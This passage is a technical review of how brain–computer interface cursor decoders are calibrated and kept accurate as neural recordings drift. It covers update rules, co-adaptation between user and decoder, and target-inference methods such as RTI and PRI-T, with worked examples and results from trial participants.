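*Less is more* (Alcolea, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reduced assistance on a fixed schedule, in which the weight on a preprogrammed cursor's velocity started at 0.8 and fell by 0.2 in each block until it reached zero. The study tested four decoders, only one of which used assistance, on 48 able-bodied volunteers. They wore a glove that measured the joints of the hand, and a neural network turned their movements into artificial firing rates, which allowed a far larger sample than implants do. Users of the assisted decoder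 went on to hit 56% of targets, compared with 39% for ReFIT and 26% for an ordinary Kalman filter. The decoders also differed in structure, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of assistance.

The preprogrammed cursor in that study followed its own path, whatever the decoded cursor was doing. In Merel and colleagues' scheme, the help starts from the controlled cursor's position, so it pulls the cursor back towards the target after an error. Either kind of help becomes a problem if it goes on too long. When β is near 1, the cursor reaches the target whatever the user does, and the data no longer contain the errors and corrections that made closed-loop control worth recording.

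### Three ways to update

Step 6 leaves open how to update the decoder. Let W_k be the decoder's weights during reach k, D_k the data from that reach, and L(W; D) the sum of squared differences between the decoder's output and the labels. "Argmin" stands for the weights that make L smallest. Merel and colleagues analyse three rules:

| Rule | Next decoder, W_{k+1} | Growth of regret over K reaches |
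|---|---|---|
| Gradient step | W_k − η_k ∇L(W_k; D_k) | √K, or log K under restrictive conditions |
| Moving average | (1 − λ) W_k + λ argmin L(W; D_k) | K |
| Refit on all data | argmin L(W; D_1, …, D_k) | log K |

The gradient step adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the latest reach, by an amount that depends on the step size η_k. The moving average fits a new decoder to the latest reach and mixes it with the old one. Refitting trains a new decoder on all the data recorded so far.

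Regret measures how much worse the changing decoder did than the best single decoder would have done, had someone known it from the start:

Regret_K = Σ [L(W_k; D_k) − L(W*; D_k)]

The sum runs over the K reaches, and W* is that best fixed decoder. Even W* makes errors, because neural activity is noisy and the decoder has no access to the target. The important measure is regret per reach. Ignoring constant factors, which the bounds do not settle, a bound that grows like √K gives 0.1 per reach after 100 reaches and 0.01 after 10,000. A bound that grows like log K gives about 0.05 and 0.001. A bound that grows like K stays at 1 per reach, so it does not guarantee that the decoder ever closes the gap with W*. The moving average has this weakness because it keeps discounting old data, so its estimate always rests mainly on a few recent reaches.

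These worst-case bounds assume a linear decoder and a user whose neural tuning stays the same. Error is also measured against the intention model's labels, so even a decoder with no regret would reproduce that model's mistakes.

In simulation, the rules ranked as the bounds suggest. Merel and colleagues simulated a cursor moving in three dimensions and neurons whose noise was about as large as their signal, and repeated the learning procedure 100 times for each rule. Refitting on all data did best and the moving average did worst, though the moving average performed reasonably when the newest fit had a weight of 0.9. Performance levelled off after fewer than ten reaches for both the gradient step and the full refit. A decoder trained on one reach moved the cursor more or less at random, while one trained on twenty mostly moved it straight to the target. The gradient step's result is somewhat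 optimistic, because the researchers tried several step sizes and reported one that worked well. They could not test step sizes beforehand in this way with a real user, and a step that is too large makes learning diverge.

Refitting on all the data is therefore the natural choice for a first calibration. It has almost nothing to tune, and the extra computation is trivial because there is so little data. Gradient steps make more sense when data are plentiful and computation is scarce, but a clinical trial has little data and ample computation.

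The argument changes if old data are wrong. Suppose the user was distracted during one batch and its labels are meaningless. With a moving average and λ = 0.2, that batch makes up 20% of the decoder straight away but only about 2% ten updates later. If the software instead refits on all data, and the bad batch was the first of eleven equal ones, it still makes up 9% of the training set. The moving average reacts more strongly to a bad batch but then forgets it. Forgetting also helps with drift, because data that were correct last week can be misleading today. Gradient steps can also follow drift, and their regret still grows only like √K if the total change in tuning is limited. A full refit that gives older data exponentially less weight is a compromise between the moving average and a refit that weights all data equally.

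### An arm with 26 joints

The cursor rules need a well-defined direction towards the target, and there isn't one when the user controls each joint of an arm. Many combinations of joint angles put the hand in the same place, and how bending the elbow moves the hand depends on the angle of the shoulder, so rotating the vector of joint velocities "towards the target" has no clear meaning.

Merel and colleagues instead got their labels from an optimal-control solver, a program that searches for the movement with the lowest penalty. A simulated macaque arm with 26 joint angles had to reach a wand at a random position and touch it with two fingers. The penalty at first depended on the distance from the wrist to the wand. Once the wrist was close enough, it also depended on how far the thumb and middle finger were from two points on the wand. At each time step, the solver took the arm's current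 posture and returned a small change for all 26 angles, which became the label.

The decoder improved within a small number of reaches, and refitting on all data again did well. After two reaches, the joints often moved slowly or the wrong way, but after thirty, their movements closely matched the solver's. The decoder soon learned how neural activity related to the shoulder, which nearly every reach used, but learned about some finger joints only gradually. Closed-loop training concentrates the data on whatever the task requires, which explains how so few reaches could be enough to train a decoder for so many joints. It also means that a decoder trained on reaching may do poorly at a task that depends on the fingertips.

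In the simulation, the researchers generated the neural activity from the solver's own commands, so the labels in the main results were correct by construction, although they also tested users who deviated from the labels. A real user might raise the shoulder where the solver would bend the elbow, and both movements would touch the wand. A cursor user who wants to reach a target quickly has far less choice, so an intention model for an arm requires stronger assumptions about what the user intends.

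### From a stationary cursor to control within three minutes

If closed-loop data are better and the software can update every few seconds, the open-loop stage may be unnecessary. Brandman, Hosman and colleagues dropped it in *Rapid calibration of an intracortical brain–computer interface for people with tetraplegia* (2018). Their group's earlier protocol had taken 11 minutes, with two minutes of open-loop imagery and nine of control with gradually decreasing assistance, plus pauses of up to a minute while a technician refitted the decoder. That is a long time for someone with ALS or a brainstem stroke who struggles to stay alert.

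The new procedure starts with a decoder that keeps the cursor still regardless of the neural activity. A target appears and the user tries to move the cursor to it. Every 20 milliseconds, the software stores 40 features of the neural activity along with the unit vector from the cursor to the target. After two to five seconds, it fits the decoder for the first time and the cursor begins to move, though badly. The software then refits the decoder every two to five seconds on the growing set of data.

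Fitting anything to so few seconds of data takes some care. With Y for the labels so far (two rows, one column per time bin) and Z for the features (40 rows), the Kalman filter's model of how features depend on intended velocity is

H = ZYᵀ(YYᵀ + αI)⁻¹, with α = 0.001

While the cursor sits still and there has been only one target, every label is the same vector. The matrix YYᵀ then has no inverse, because the labels cover only one direction. Adding the small term αI makes it invertible, and the term's influence fades as the user tries more targets. In the terms used above, this is a refit on all data. Brandman and colleagues also tested a nonlinear decoder, which averages the stored labels from moments when neural activity was similar to the present activity. To keep it fast, they limited how much data it stored and set aside an equal share for each of eight directions. When a share was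 full, new data replaced the oldest for that direction, so the decoder could discard old data and still keep examples of every direction.

With the nonlinear decoder, the three participants' times to reach a target came within 5% of their best level after 43, 136 and 100 seconds of calibration, according to fitted curves. With the Kalman filter, three minutes of calibration gave a higher bit rate than one, but five minutes gave no significant further improvement.

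One comparison isolated the effect of frequent updating. Researchers gave two Kalman filters the same minute of open-loop data and then two minutes of closed-loop calibration, refitting one every three to five seconds and the other only at the end. Bit rate, time to target and changes of direction did not differ significantly, though a small study could miss a modest effect. The main advantage of rapid updating seems to be that the user gets control sooner and nobody has to stop for a technician. There is no sign that it produces a better final decoder from the same amount of data.

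It was participant T5's first day of controlling a cursor. The researchers read him instructions saying that the cursor might go left when he was trying to go right, but that he should "keep trying to move it towards the target" and imagine one continuous movement rather than a series of repeated ones. Such instructions help make the intention labels accurate, because they ask the user to behave as the labels assume. The instructions failed on the first attempt. After about a minute T5 asked "when should I start?", and until then the software had been pairing his neural activity with an intention he didn't have. The researchers explained again and restarted, and he reached a target 37 seconds into a calibration.

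### When the user learns too

The regret bounds assume that the user's neural activity is a fixed target for the decoder to learn. Merel and colleagues think this assumption is reasonable for a few minutes of training, but it isn't over days and weeks, because people and monkeys learn to use whatever decoder they have.

Users can learn to control a decoder even if it is never refitted. Lebedev (2017), in a commentary on *Emergence of a Stable Cortical Map for Neuroprosthetic Control*, describes an experiment in which Ganguly and Carmena fitted a linear decoder to 10 to 15 neurons in a monkey's motor cortex and then kept it fixed for several weeks. The neurons' activity changed until it settled into a stable pattern that moved the cursor accurately. Monkeys also learned to use decoders whose weights the researchers had randomly shuffled among the neurons, which removed any relation to the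 neurons' original tuning. This learning takes days to weeks, so clinical researchers prefer to fit the decoder to the user. But because users can learn in this way, the relationship between their neural activity and their intentions depends partly on the decoder they have been practising with.

A small calculation shows what happens when both sides adapt. Suppose that a decoder turns every movement by an angle r, and that the user aims off by an angle u to compensate. The cursor's error is e = r + u. The labels always point at the target, so to a decoder fitted on the latest data the right rotation looks like −u. A moving average with weight λ therefore changes r by −λe. If the user meanwhile corrects a fraction b of the error, the next error is

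e′ = (1 − λ − b) e

With r = 30 degrees, u = 0 and λ = b = 0.5, the error disappears after one update. With λ = b = 1, the decoder and the user each correct the full 30 degrees, so the cursor goes 30 degrees the other way and keeps alternating. If the user also overcorrects, the error grows. With slower rates, λ = 0.3 and b = 0.1, the error shrinks smoothly to zero, with the decoder making 22.5 degrees of the correction and the user 7.5. The user now aims 7.5 degrees to one side to go straight, and the resulting activity is labelled as the activity for going straight.

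*Neural Plasticity in Sensorimotor Brain–Machine Interfaces* (2023) reports the same danger in fuller models of learning, where the user and decoder together can become unstable if their learning rates are poorly matched. It also reports that retraining the decoder from scratch every day, especially with a new selection of neural features, disrupts the user's learning. Occasional adaptation leads to much the same signs of skill as a fixed decoder, even when the recordings gradually drift. The best evidence that the two kinds of learning can coexist comes from *Closed-loop decoder adaptation shapes neural plasticity for skillful neuroprosthetic control* (Orsborn and colleagues, 2014). They adapted the decoder to improve initial performance and to compensate for changes in the recordings, and neural activity still kept changing in useful ways. Performance improved, and the skill lasted and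 became more resistant to interference from the networks that control the body's own movements.

The rule that gives the lowest regret in the first three minutes is not necessarily the best one for the third month. A newly refitted decoder may match today's activity slightly better but undo some of what the user has learned. Keeping the decoder fixed after calibration, as the BrainGate researchers did, at least lets the user practise with a decoder that doesn't change.

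It is harder to establish whether the user and decoder achieve more by adapting together than either could by adapting alone. *Co-adaptive learning over a countable space* (2016) proves that, under mild assumptions, joint adaptation can outperform learning with a fixed decoder. In experiments, however, performance may improve while both adapt even though only one side's changes helped, and *Encoder-Decoder Optimization for Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2015) points out that this is difficult to distinguish from real synergy.

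A related problem affects attempts to measure how users learn. Suppose one user always corrects 20% of the error, while another anticipates the decoder's update and corrects 40% of the error it will leave. If λ = 0.5, the decoder leaves half the error, so both users correct 20% and behave identically. If the researchers lower λ to 0.25, the decoder leaves 75%, so the second user corrects 30% while the first still corrects 20%. Data from a single setting would fit both accounts, even though they predict different behavior at other settings. Waggoner (2026), in *On the Identifiability of User Adaptation in Co-Adaptive Neural Interfaces*, raises this kind of objection to an experiment by Madduri and colleagues, in which people controlled an interface with muscle signals while its decoder adapted. Waggoner accepts that their method recovers how user and decoder change together, but shows that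 it does not in general identify the user's own way of adapting. This matters if researchers want to predict or shape what users will do with a different decoder.

Another response to user learning is to make the decoder easier to learn. Alcolea and colleagues' best decoder offered only nine commands: up, down, left and right at two speeds each, and stop. Volunteers using it hit 93% of targets, against 56% with the best continuous decoder. A monkey with an implant succeeded on 61% of trials with the nine commands and 37% with a continuous decoder. Part of the gain probably comes from suppressing noise, since small fluctuations in neural activity no longer move the cursor. Still, the volunteers' artificial neurons encoded their hand movements in a fixed way, and the volunteers had to learn which movements to make.

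All of these procedures take the target from the task, but in everyday use no set task specifies the target. *Closed-Loop Neuroprosthetics* (2026) still considers continuous recalibration during use essential for interfaces to become everyday devices. But *Guiding functional reorganization of motor redundancy using a body-machine interface* (2020) warns that decoder adaptation may not be feasible when researchers cannot reasonably estimate what the user intends.

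## Working out the target during everyday cursor use

When no task specifies the target, the software still has the cursor's path, the neural activity that produced it and the locations of the user's clicks. Researchers in the BrainGate2 trial have turned these into training labels in two ways. Retrospective target inference (RTI) treats the location of each click as the target of the movement that led to it. A later method, probabilistic retrospective inference of targets (PRI-T), estimates the user's intended target at every moment from the cursor's path, with or without clicks.

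### How quickly a decoder goes out of date

Wilson and colleagues measured two kinds of drift in 73 sessions that participant T5 completed over five years. If an electrode's average firing rate shifts while its preferred direction stays the same, the decoder adds a constant push to the cursor. If the preferred directions or the strength of tuning change, the decoder's weights no longer match the neural activity.

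They expressed the constant push as a fraction of the velocity the decoder produces when the user is far from the target and trying hardest. It averaged 0.24 in later blocks of the session in which they fitted the decoder. After one to two weeks, the median was 0.79. At that level, full effort moves the cursor at 1.79 times normal speed with the push and 0.21 times normal speed against it, which the researchers describe as almost impossible to control.

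To measure changes in tuning, they fitted a separate decoder to each session and calculated the angle between the two sets of weights. Decoders from different blocks of the same session already differed by about 41 degrees, so some of the angle must be estimation noise. When sessions were one to two weeks apart, the angle was 71 degrees, and R², the share of variance that the old decoder explained, fell from 0.39 to 0.21. The angle is measured in a space with one dimension per weight, so the old decoder's cursor signal gets weaker relative to the noise and may also turn, but the cursor does not go 71 degrees off course.

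T5's recordings may be unusually unstable. *Neural subspaces of imagined movements in parietal cortex remain stable* (Bashford, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2024) describes two people who imagined reaching to targets over periods of 1,106 and 871 days. The structure of their neural activity stayed stable once the researchers had aligned the recordings. But the alignment method needs corresponding time points from both of the days being compared, which a repeated task provides and web browsing does not. Card and colleagues found that the pattern of electrodes that responded when their participant spoke stayed similar over 18 months on three of his four arrays, but that pattern could persist even if the electrodes' preferred directions changed.

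Recordings from monkeys are often steadier than those from people, and Jarosiewicz and colleagues suggest some reasons in their typing study. The wire bundle on a human array is 13 centimetres long, compared with 3 centimetres in a monkey, and picks up more electrical noise. The human brain also moves more inside the skull, and people use these interfaces at home, where there is more interference than in a laboratory.

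### Removing the constant push

One way to correct for a shifted firing rate is to keep re-estimating the average and subtracting it. Jarosiewicz and colleagues did this during pauses in typing, but it works badly while the user is steering. If the decoder starts pushing the cursor left, the user pushes right to compensate, and the extra activity becomes part of the new average. Subtracting that average then removes some of the user's correction, so the user has to keep pushing.

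They therefore estimated the push from the decoded velocities. The software kept a running average of the fastest third of these velocities and subtracted it from every subsequent command. If there is no push, fast movements in all directions cancel out in the average. A push speeds up movements in its direction and slows movements against it, so the average of the fast ones points in the direction of the push.

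This correction also assumes that, over time, the user intends to move in all directions about equally. Typing on a keyboard arranged in a circle comes close to that. If someone spent several minutes dragging things to the right, the software would begin to treat the intended rightward movement as an error.

### Working back from a click

Correcting the average doesn't account for changes in preferred directions, so the decoder needs new labels to adapt to them. In RTI, the software waits until the user selects something, then labels the preceding movement as aimed at the selected location, just as it would with an instructed target.

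In an instructed task, the software also has the time at which the target appeared. In typing, the user may have been thinking about the next word, reading, or resting. Jarosiewicz and colleagues used three rules to pick out the time bins in which the user was probably steering towards the selected key:

- They used only the last five seconds before each selection.
- They kept a bin only if the cursor was getting closer to the key.
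- They dropped bins in which the cursor was already within a certain distance of the key, or within a certain time of the selection.

It makes sense to drop the bins near the key because an error in the assumed target position changes the direction label more at short distances. If the user was aiming at a point 30 pixels from where the click landed, the label is wrong by about 4 degrees when the cursor is 400 pixels away, but by about 37 degrees when it is 40 pixels away. Dropping the nearby bins also limits the error from an accidental click on a neighbouring key, for the same reason.

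Keeping only the moments when the cursor moved closer to the key is more of a compromise. This rule removes moments when the user was doing something else, but also moments when the user was trying to reach the key and the decoder sent the cursor the wrong way. The latter would have been the most useful for correcting the decoder.

Four participants tested the method in 19 sessions. In each session, they first typed for an average of 16 minutes with the standard decoder, which was calibrated on instructed targets. The researchers then fitted the RTI decoder to that typing data, and the participant continued with it. Typing speed averaged 12.0 correct characters a minute with the RTI decoder and 11.4 with the standard one. The mean difference was 0.60 with a standard error of 0.58, so the study gives no evidence that either is faster. The standard decoder always came first, so participants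 had more practice when they used the RTI decoder, but there had also been more drift since the original calibration. With those reservations, labels inferred from typing were about as useful as labels from instructed targets.

Two of the participants then typed at their own pace for an hour or more, pausing whenever they wanted. During each pause, the software refitted the decoder to the latest 20 to 60 minutes of typing. Typing speed did not decline significantly in any of five sessions. In two other sessions, the researchers switched off the refitting and both corrections for average firing rates without telling the participants, and typing speed declined sharply both times.

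In one of those sessions, participant T7 soon lost the ability to type, so the researchers restored only the corrections for firing rates. He then made 11.6 correct selections a minute, compared with 5.4 in his first block. A newly fitted RTI decoder gave 11.1, and the original decoder, by then an hour old, gave 13.5. Shifts in average firing rates had evidently caused most of the problem, and over such a short time the inferred labels brought no measurable improvement.

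They should matter more over days and weeks. Participant T6 typed in six sessions over 42 days, with no instructed targets after the first day, and remained at least about as fast as at the start. The series ended because the separate decoder that detected clicks had become unreliable. In *Retrospectively supervised click decoder calibration for self-calibrating point-and-click brain–computer interfaces*, Jarosiewicz, Sarma and colleagues (2016) extended the approach to clicks. They labelled activity as a click wherever the decoder had detected one during use, and as movement wherever the RTI rules indicated steering. T9, a participant with ALS, used this system to type freely in 11 sessions over 29 days. The click labels depend more on the decoder than the movement labels do, because when the decoder misses a click, there is no record that the user attempted one.

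### Inferring the target from the whole path

RTI has no data to use while a person reads a page or opens a menu by hovering over it. Yet a cursor that moves steadily towards one corner of the screen suggests a target there, even if no click follows. PRI-T uses such evidence in a hidden Markov model, a standard statistical model in which a hidden state changes over time and produces noisy observations. Here the hidden state is the target, and the observations are the cursor's movements.

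Wilson and colleagues divide the screen into a grid of 20 by 20 squares, so there are 400 possible targets, all equally likely at the start. Time advances in steps of 20 milliseconds. From one step to the next, the target stays in the same square with probability 0.999 and otherwise moves to any of the other 399 with equal probability:

P(same square) = 0.999

P(a particular other square) = 0.001 / 399 ≈ 0.0000025

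Taken literally, the first number means that a target lasts 20 seconds on average, although T5's reaches took only a second or so. In practice, it keeps the inferred target from jumping whenever the cursor wobbles. The researchers could have tailored the probabilities to a keyboard by using how often one letter follows another, much as speech interfaces use language models, but they kept the probabilities uniform so that the method would suit any task.

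The model also specifies how a cursor moves when the user has a given target. Let θ be the angle between the cursor's heading and the direction to the target. PRI-T assumes that θ follows a von Mises distribution, which resembles a bell curve wrapped around a circle:

P(θ | target) = exp(κ cos θ) / (2π I₀(κ))

Here I₀(κ) is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The concentration κ expresses how reliably the cursor heads for the target. If κ is 0, all headings are equally likely. If κ is 2, a heading straight towards the target is 7 times as likely as one at right angles to it and 55 times as likely as one directly away from it. This is a noisier form of the intention model, and it uses the same exponential as Boltzmann rationality, with cos θ as the value of a heading.

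Headings become less informative close to the target, where a small sideways movement changes the angle a great deal. PRI-T therefore reduces the concentration at short distances. With d for the distance from the cursor to the candidate square,

κ(d) = κ₀ / (1 + exp(−β(d − d₀)))

When the cursor is far from the target, κ is close to its maximum, κ₀. It drops to half of κ₀ at distance d₀ and keeps falling as the cursor gets closer, at a rate set by β. The model can also include clicks, through a factor that makes a click more likely when the cursor is near the target.

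The software then looks for the sequence of targets that best explains a whole stretch of movement. Trying every sequence would be impossible, since even two seconds of data allow 400 to the power of 100 of them. The Viterbi algorithm finds the best one by keeping a single score for each square at each step:

S_t(j) = log P(θ_t | j) + max over i of [S_{t−1}(i) + log P(i → j)]

S_t(j) is the log probability of the most likely sequence that ends in square j at time t. To compute it, the algorithm finds the most likely way to reach j from any square i at the previous step and adds the evidence from the current heading. It then picks the highest final score and traces the choices back to the beginning. The amount of computation grows only in proportion to the length of the recording.

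With the numbers above, switching to another square is about 400,000 times less likely than staying, so the evidence for a switch must outweigh a difference of 12.9 on the logarithmic scale. If the cursor turns and heads straight for a different square, at right angles to the previous one, each step with κ = 2 adds 2 in favour of the new square. Seven steps, or 0.14 seconds, are then enough to infer a switch. However, successive headings are not independent, because interfaces smooth the cursor's velocity, and a model that treats them as independent will tend to be too confident.

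A second algorithm, called forward–backward, gives the probability of each square at each time step, in light of all the movements before and after it. PRI-T uses the square of the highest of these probabilities as a weight w_t. Time steps with a probability of 0.9 have a weight of 0.81, while those with 0.3 have only 0.09. The pseudo-label is the position error vector for the inferred target g_t, and the new decoder W minimises the weighted squared error:

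Σ w_t ‖(g_t − x_t) − Wᵀr_t‖²

where x_t is the cursor's position and r_t the firing rates, together with a constant term. Except for the weights, this is the same least-squares fit as with instructed targets.

PRI-T has more settings to choose than RTI. For T5, the researchers chose κ₀, β and d₀ by testing which values led to the best decoders on recordings with known targets. Because PRI-T is meant to work without known targets, they also tried choosing the values that gave the Viterbi sequence the highest probability. This needs no labels, and the resulting decoders were only slightly worse.

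### A worked example with two targets

Suppose that there are only two possible targets, one to the right of the cursor, at 0 degrees, and one straight up, at 90 degrees. Both are far away and equally likely, the target does not change, and κ is 2. In three successive steps the cursor heads in the directions 20, 10 and 30 degrees. The constant I₀(κ) cancels when we compare the two targets, so the logarithm of the odds is

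2 × [(cos 20° − cos 70°) + (cos 10° − cos 80°) + (cos 30° − cos 60°)] = 2 × (0.60 + 0.81 + 0.37) ≈ 3.55

and the odds are e^3.55, or about 35 to 1 in favour of the target on the right. None of the headings pointed straight at it, but three imprecise headings were enough to make its probability 97%.

Now suppose the user has exactly the same intention, but drift has made the decoder turn every movement by 60 degrees. The headings become 80, 70 and 90 degrees, and the log odds become

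2 × [(cos 80° − cos 10°) + (cos 70° − cos 20°) + (cos 90° − cos 0°)] = 2 × (−0.81 − 0.60 − 1.00) ≈ −4.82

This gives odds of about 124 to 1 for the upper target, which the user does not want. The wrong target now has a probability of 99%, higher than the right one had before, so its labels get a larger weight, 0.98 compared with 0.94. The weights measure how consistent the headings are with one of the candidates, and a systematic rotation can make them perfectly consistent with the wrong one. Refitting would reinforce the decoder's error, because its output averaged 80 degrees and the new labels point to 90, while the user intended about 20.

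Similar errors occur in other interfaces. *CFSPMNet* (2026) decodes imagined movement from scalp electrodes in stroke patients. A stroke can alter brain activity enough to make a confident prediction wrong, and bad pseudo-labels can then reinforce incorrect feedback. The system therefore accepts a label only if the neural activity also fits the expected pattern for that movement. Such a check is harder to devise for cursor drift because the usual pattern has changed.

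### How the user's corrections repair the inference

The example stopped after three steps. In closed loop, the user sees the cursor going up and to the right instead of just to the right, and responds. Suppose both targets are 500 pixels away and, for simplicity, that the user always aims straight from the cursor to the right-hand target. The cursor then always moves at 60 degrees to the line between it and that target. It follows a curve but still gets closer, because the angle is less than 90 degrees.

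When the cursor has covered half the distance to the target, it is about 410 pixels to the right of its starting point and 233 above it, heading 9 degrees below the horizontal. The right-hand target is now 69 degrees below the horizontal, so the heading is still 60 degrees off, as it has been throughout. The upper target is now behind the cursor, 156 degrees from its heading. With κ = 2, a single step at this point favours the correct target by about 17 to 1, whereas each step at the start favoured the wrong one by 2 to 1. The path as a whole soon favours the correct target too.

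Once the target is identified correctly, the labels for the entire path are correct too, including those for its misleading beginning. Each label points 60 degrees clockwise from the decoder's output, so refitting the decoder on these labels removes the rotation. With 400 candidate squares instead of two, another square might fit part of the curve better, but it won't remain the better fit for long if the cursor ends up at the real target and stops there.

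Recorded data do not contain these corrections. When researchers test an old decoder on a later recording, they feed it neural activity from a time when the user was reacting to a cursor moved by another decoder. The old decoder would have moved the cursor differently, but the user never saw those movements and so never tried to correct them. Target inference then relies only on the misdirected output, as in the first three steps of the example.

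The repair also has a limit, because a user who keeps aiming at the target drives the cursor away from it if the decoder turns movements by more than 90 degrees. Jarosiewicz and colleagues tested this in a simulation with 80 neurons. They changed the preferred directions of some or all of the neurons by random amounts and let RTI refit the decoder after each three-minute block. RTI always restored control when a quarter or half of the neurons had changed, and did so in 17 of 20 runs when three quarters had. When all of them had changed, it succeeded in only two runs, where the random changes cancelled out well enough for the cursor to reach four targets in the first block. Those four targets provided usable labels, the refitted decoder reached more targets, and control was perfect within four blocks. The simulated user always aimed straight at the target, and a person who deliberately aimed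 to one side might recover from larger changes.

### Matching neural activity from one day to another

Another family of methods does not use targets. Motor cortex activity has far fewer independent patterns than there are electrodes, and these patterns may persist even if individual electrodes stop recording some neurons and start recording others. Researchers therefore look for a transformation that makes the distribution of today's activity match that of a reference day. If the transformation also restores the relationship between activity and intention, they can keep using the reference day's decoder.

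Degenhart, Bishop and colleagues (2020), in *Stabilization of a brain-computer interface via the alignment of low-dimensional spaces*, used factor analysis, which summarises the activity of many electrodes with a few shared factors. Their stabiliser looks for electrodes whose relationship to the factors has changed little, then finds the rotation that best aligns today's factors with the old ones. Monkeys controlling a cursor regained good control after severe, abrupt changes in the recordings. The stabiliser worked even when the activity contained little information about direction, which target inference would need.

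*Adversarial Domain Adaptation for Stable Brain-Machine Interfaces* (2018) uses one neural network to compress and reconstruct brain activity. Its method, ADAN, trains another network to make the distribution of today's reconstruction errors match that of the reference day. ADAN outperformed two methods that matched the compressed activity, and it needed very little data.

Matching distributions can't fully determine how activity relates to intention, though, because different relationships can produce the same distribution. Suppose the firing rates are r = Ea, where a is the intended movement and E describes the electrodes' tuning. If the user moves equally often in every direction, rotating every a by the same angle leaves the distribution of a unchanged, and therefore also the distribution of r. Even with a perfect match, we then can't tell whether "up" in today's activity corresponds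 to "up" or "left" on the reference day. This is a failure of identifiability, so more data would not help. Settling the orientation requires extra information. The stabiliser uses the electrodes that have not changed, and target inference uses where the cursor goes on the screen.

Wilson and colleagues compared the approaches on 239 pairs of T5's sessions, chosen so that correcting average firing rates was enough to make the old decoder moderately useful. They scored each method relative to a decoder refitted with the true targets. Correcting averages alone had a median score of 0.78, while the factor-analysis stabiliser, ADAN and PRI-T scored between 0.89 and 0.91. Averaging the outputs of PRI-T and the stabiliser gave 0.96, which suggests that the two methods make partly different errors.

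When the researchers included sessions further apart, all three methods did worse, and they seemed to fail completely once the tuning had changed by about 90 degrees. PRI-T suffers from the weakness of recorded data described above, and the stabiliser runs out of unchanged electrodes.

### Sixty simulated days

Even if no method can recalibrate across a gap of several months, recalibrating every day may still work. Testing this with T5 would have taken too many of his sessions, so Wilson and colleagues simulated a user for 60 days. The simulated user steered towards targets with a 200-millisecond visual delay, and each day provided 400 seconds of control for recalibration. Each day's tuning had a correlation of 0.91 with the previous day's, which matches T5's average rate of drift. At that rate, the correlation with the original tuning falls to just over 0.5 after a week.

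The researchers ran two versions of each method. One always started from the first day's decoder or recordings, while the other, chained version started each day's recalibration from the previous day's result. The table gives the average time to complete a trial on day 60, over 200 runs.

| Method | Starting from day 0 | Chained |
|---|---|---|
| Old decoder with the best gain | 9.57 s | – |
| Factor-analysis stabiliser | 8.58 s | about twice as long as with known targets |
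| RTI | 8.37 s | 1.78 s |
| PRI-T | 7.91 s | 1.50 s |
| Refitting with known targets | 1.54 s | – |

Without chaining, all three label-free methods were almost useless by day 60. With chaining, RTI and PRI-T were statistically indistinguishable from refitting with known targets. The stabiliser also improved a lot, but the cursor was still uncontrollable in some sessions.

To find out why, the researchers let the chained stabiliser run until the decoder's weights were at least 70 degrees from the correct ones, then ran each method for five more days. The stabiliser at best avoided adding to the existing error, however much data it had, while RTI and PRI-T removed most of that error.

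The stabiliser matches today's activity to yesterday's, so any error in yesterday's alignment carries over. If each daily match adds an independent error of 5 degrees, the errors partly cancel, but their typical total still grows with the square root of the number of days, reaching about 39 degrees after 60. Target inference gets a new reference every day from the user's attempts to reach real places on the screen. If recalibration removes 70% of the existing error and adds 5 degrees of its own, the typical error settles at just over 5 degrees. This holds only while the user can still reach targets. If the error grows too large for that, wrong labels can make the next decoder worse, which leads to more wrong labels.

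PRI-T's advantage over RTI appeared when data were scarce or noisy. With only 80 seconds of data a day, PRI-T still gave control similar to refitting with known targets. When the researchers weakened the neural signal below a certain level, RTI deteriorated abruptly because the simulated user made too few selections for it to learn from. T5's signal was normally well above that level, so this problem matters mainly for people with weaker recordings.

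Two features of the simulation make target inference easier. The simulated user always pushed towards the target, as PRI-T assumes. The researchers also made each day's new component of tuning orthogonal to the old tuning, reasoning that changes in many electrodes average out. This drift weakens an accurate decoder's output much more than it changes the output's direction, and a weak, noisy cursor that goes in roughly the right direction is easier to interpret than one that is consistently 60 degrees off.

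### A month with one participant

The researchers then tested three decoders with T5 himself in sessions spread over 28 days. The first had fixed weights and was corrected only for the constant push. The second used the stabiliser without chaining, and the third used PRI-T, refitted after each four-minute block. T5 moved the cursor to targets at random positions and selected each by holding the cursor there for half a second. The blocks alternated between decoders so that fatigue or a change in the recordings during the day would affect all three. PRI-T was not given the target positions.

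T5 completed trials faster with PRI-T than with the other decoders, both early and late in the month, and its lead was largest when his tuning had changed most. On day 12, the stabiliser did no better than the fixed decoder. In open-loop tests during the second week, the correlation between decoder output and target direction was 0.14 (81%) higher for PRI-T than for the stabiliser, so both correlations were fairly low.

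The fixed decoder needed 6.83 seconds per trial on day 14 but only 3.61 on day 28, apparently because T5's activity had partly returned to its original pattern. The simulation assumed that tuning drifts steadily away from where it began, which would sometimes make old decoders look worse than they are.

The trial fairly tested whether PRI-T can recover hidden targets, but it was easy in other respects. T5 always had exactly one target and a reason to go straight to it. He also rested for 30 seconds at the start of each day so that the software could reset the average firing rates, a small interruption that a fully automatic system would have to avoid. The trial compared PRI-T with an unchained stabiliser, so the accumulation of errors in the chained version has been shown only in simulation.

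### Email, web pages and electronic books

To see whether the method works when people choose what to do with the cursor, Wilson and colleagues took recordings from three days when another participant, T11, had used his interface for email, web browsing and reading. They trained decoders on up to about an hour of this activity and tested them on blocks from the same days in which T11 had moved the cursor to instructed targets.

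PRI-T generally needed less data than RTI. It was significantly better with less than about 20 minutes of training data, although on one day RTI was slightly better between 20 and 40 minutes. The difference came partly from better labels, since on two of the three days PRI-T still did better when the researchers restricted it to the moments RTI had labelled. Adding clicks to PRI-T made almost no difference. With more data, PRI-T's decoders came closer to those trained on instructed targets but did not match them.

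For free use, the researchers rescaled each label to the cursor's speed at that moment, as ReFIT does, which reduced the influence of periods when T11 was probably reading or thinking. This greatly improved the result for T11 but not for T5. Weighting the labels by confidence had helped with T5's data but made T11's decoders worse. Someone setting up the method for a new user would need to find out which choice suits that person, but comparing decoders on instructed targets would cause the kind of interruption the method is meant to remove.

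The results from T11 show that ordinary computer use contains enough information to train a cursor decoder, but not that PRI-T would have kept him in control as his recordings drifted. The researchers chose days when he already had good control, so they inferred his targets from cursor paths produced by a working decoder, and he never used the decoders they trained.

### What has changed since

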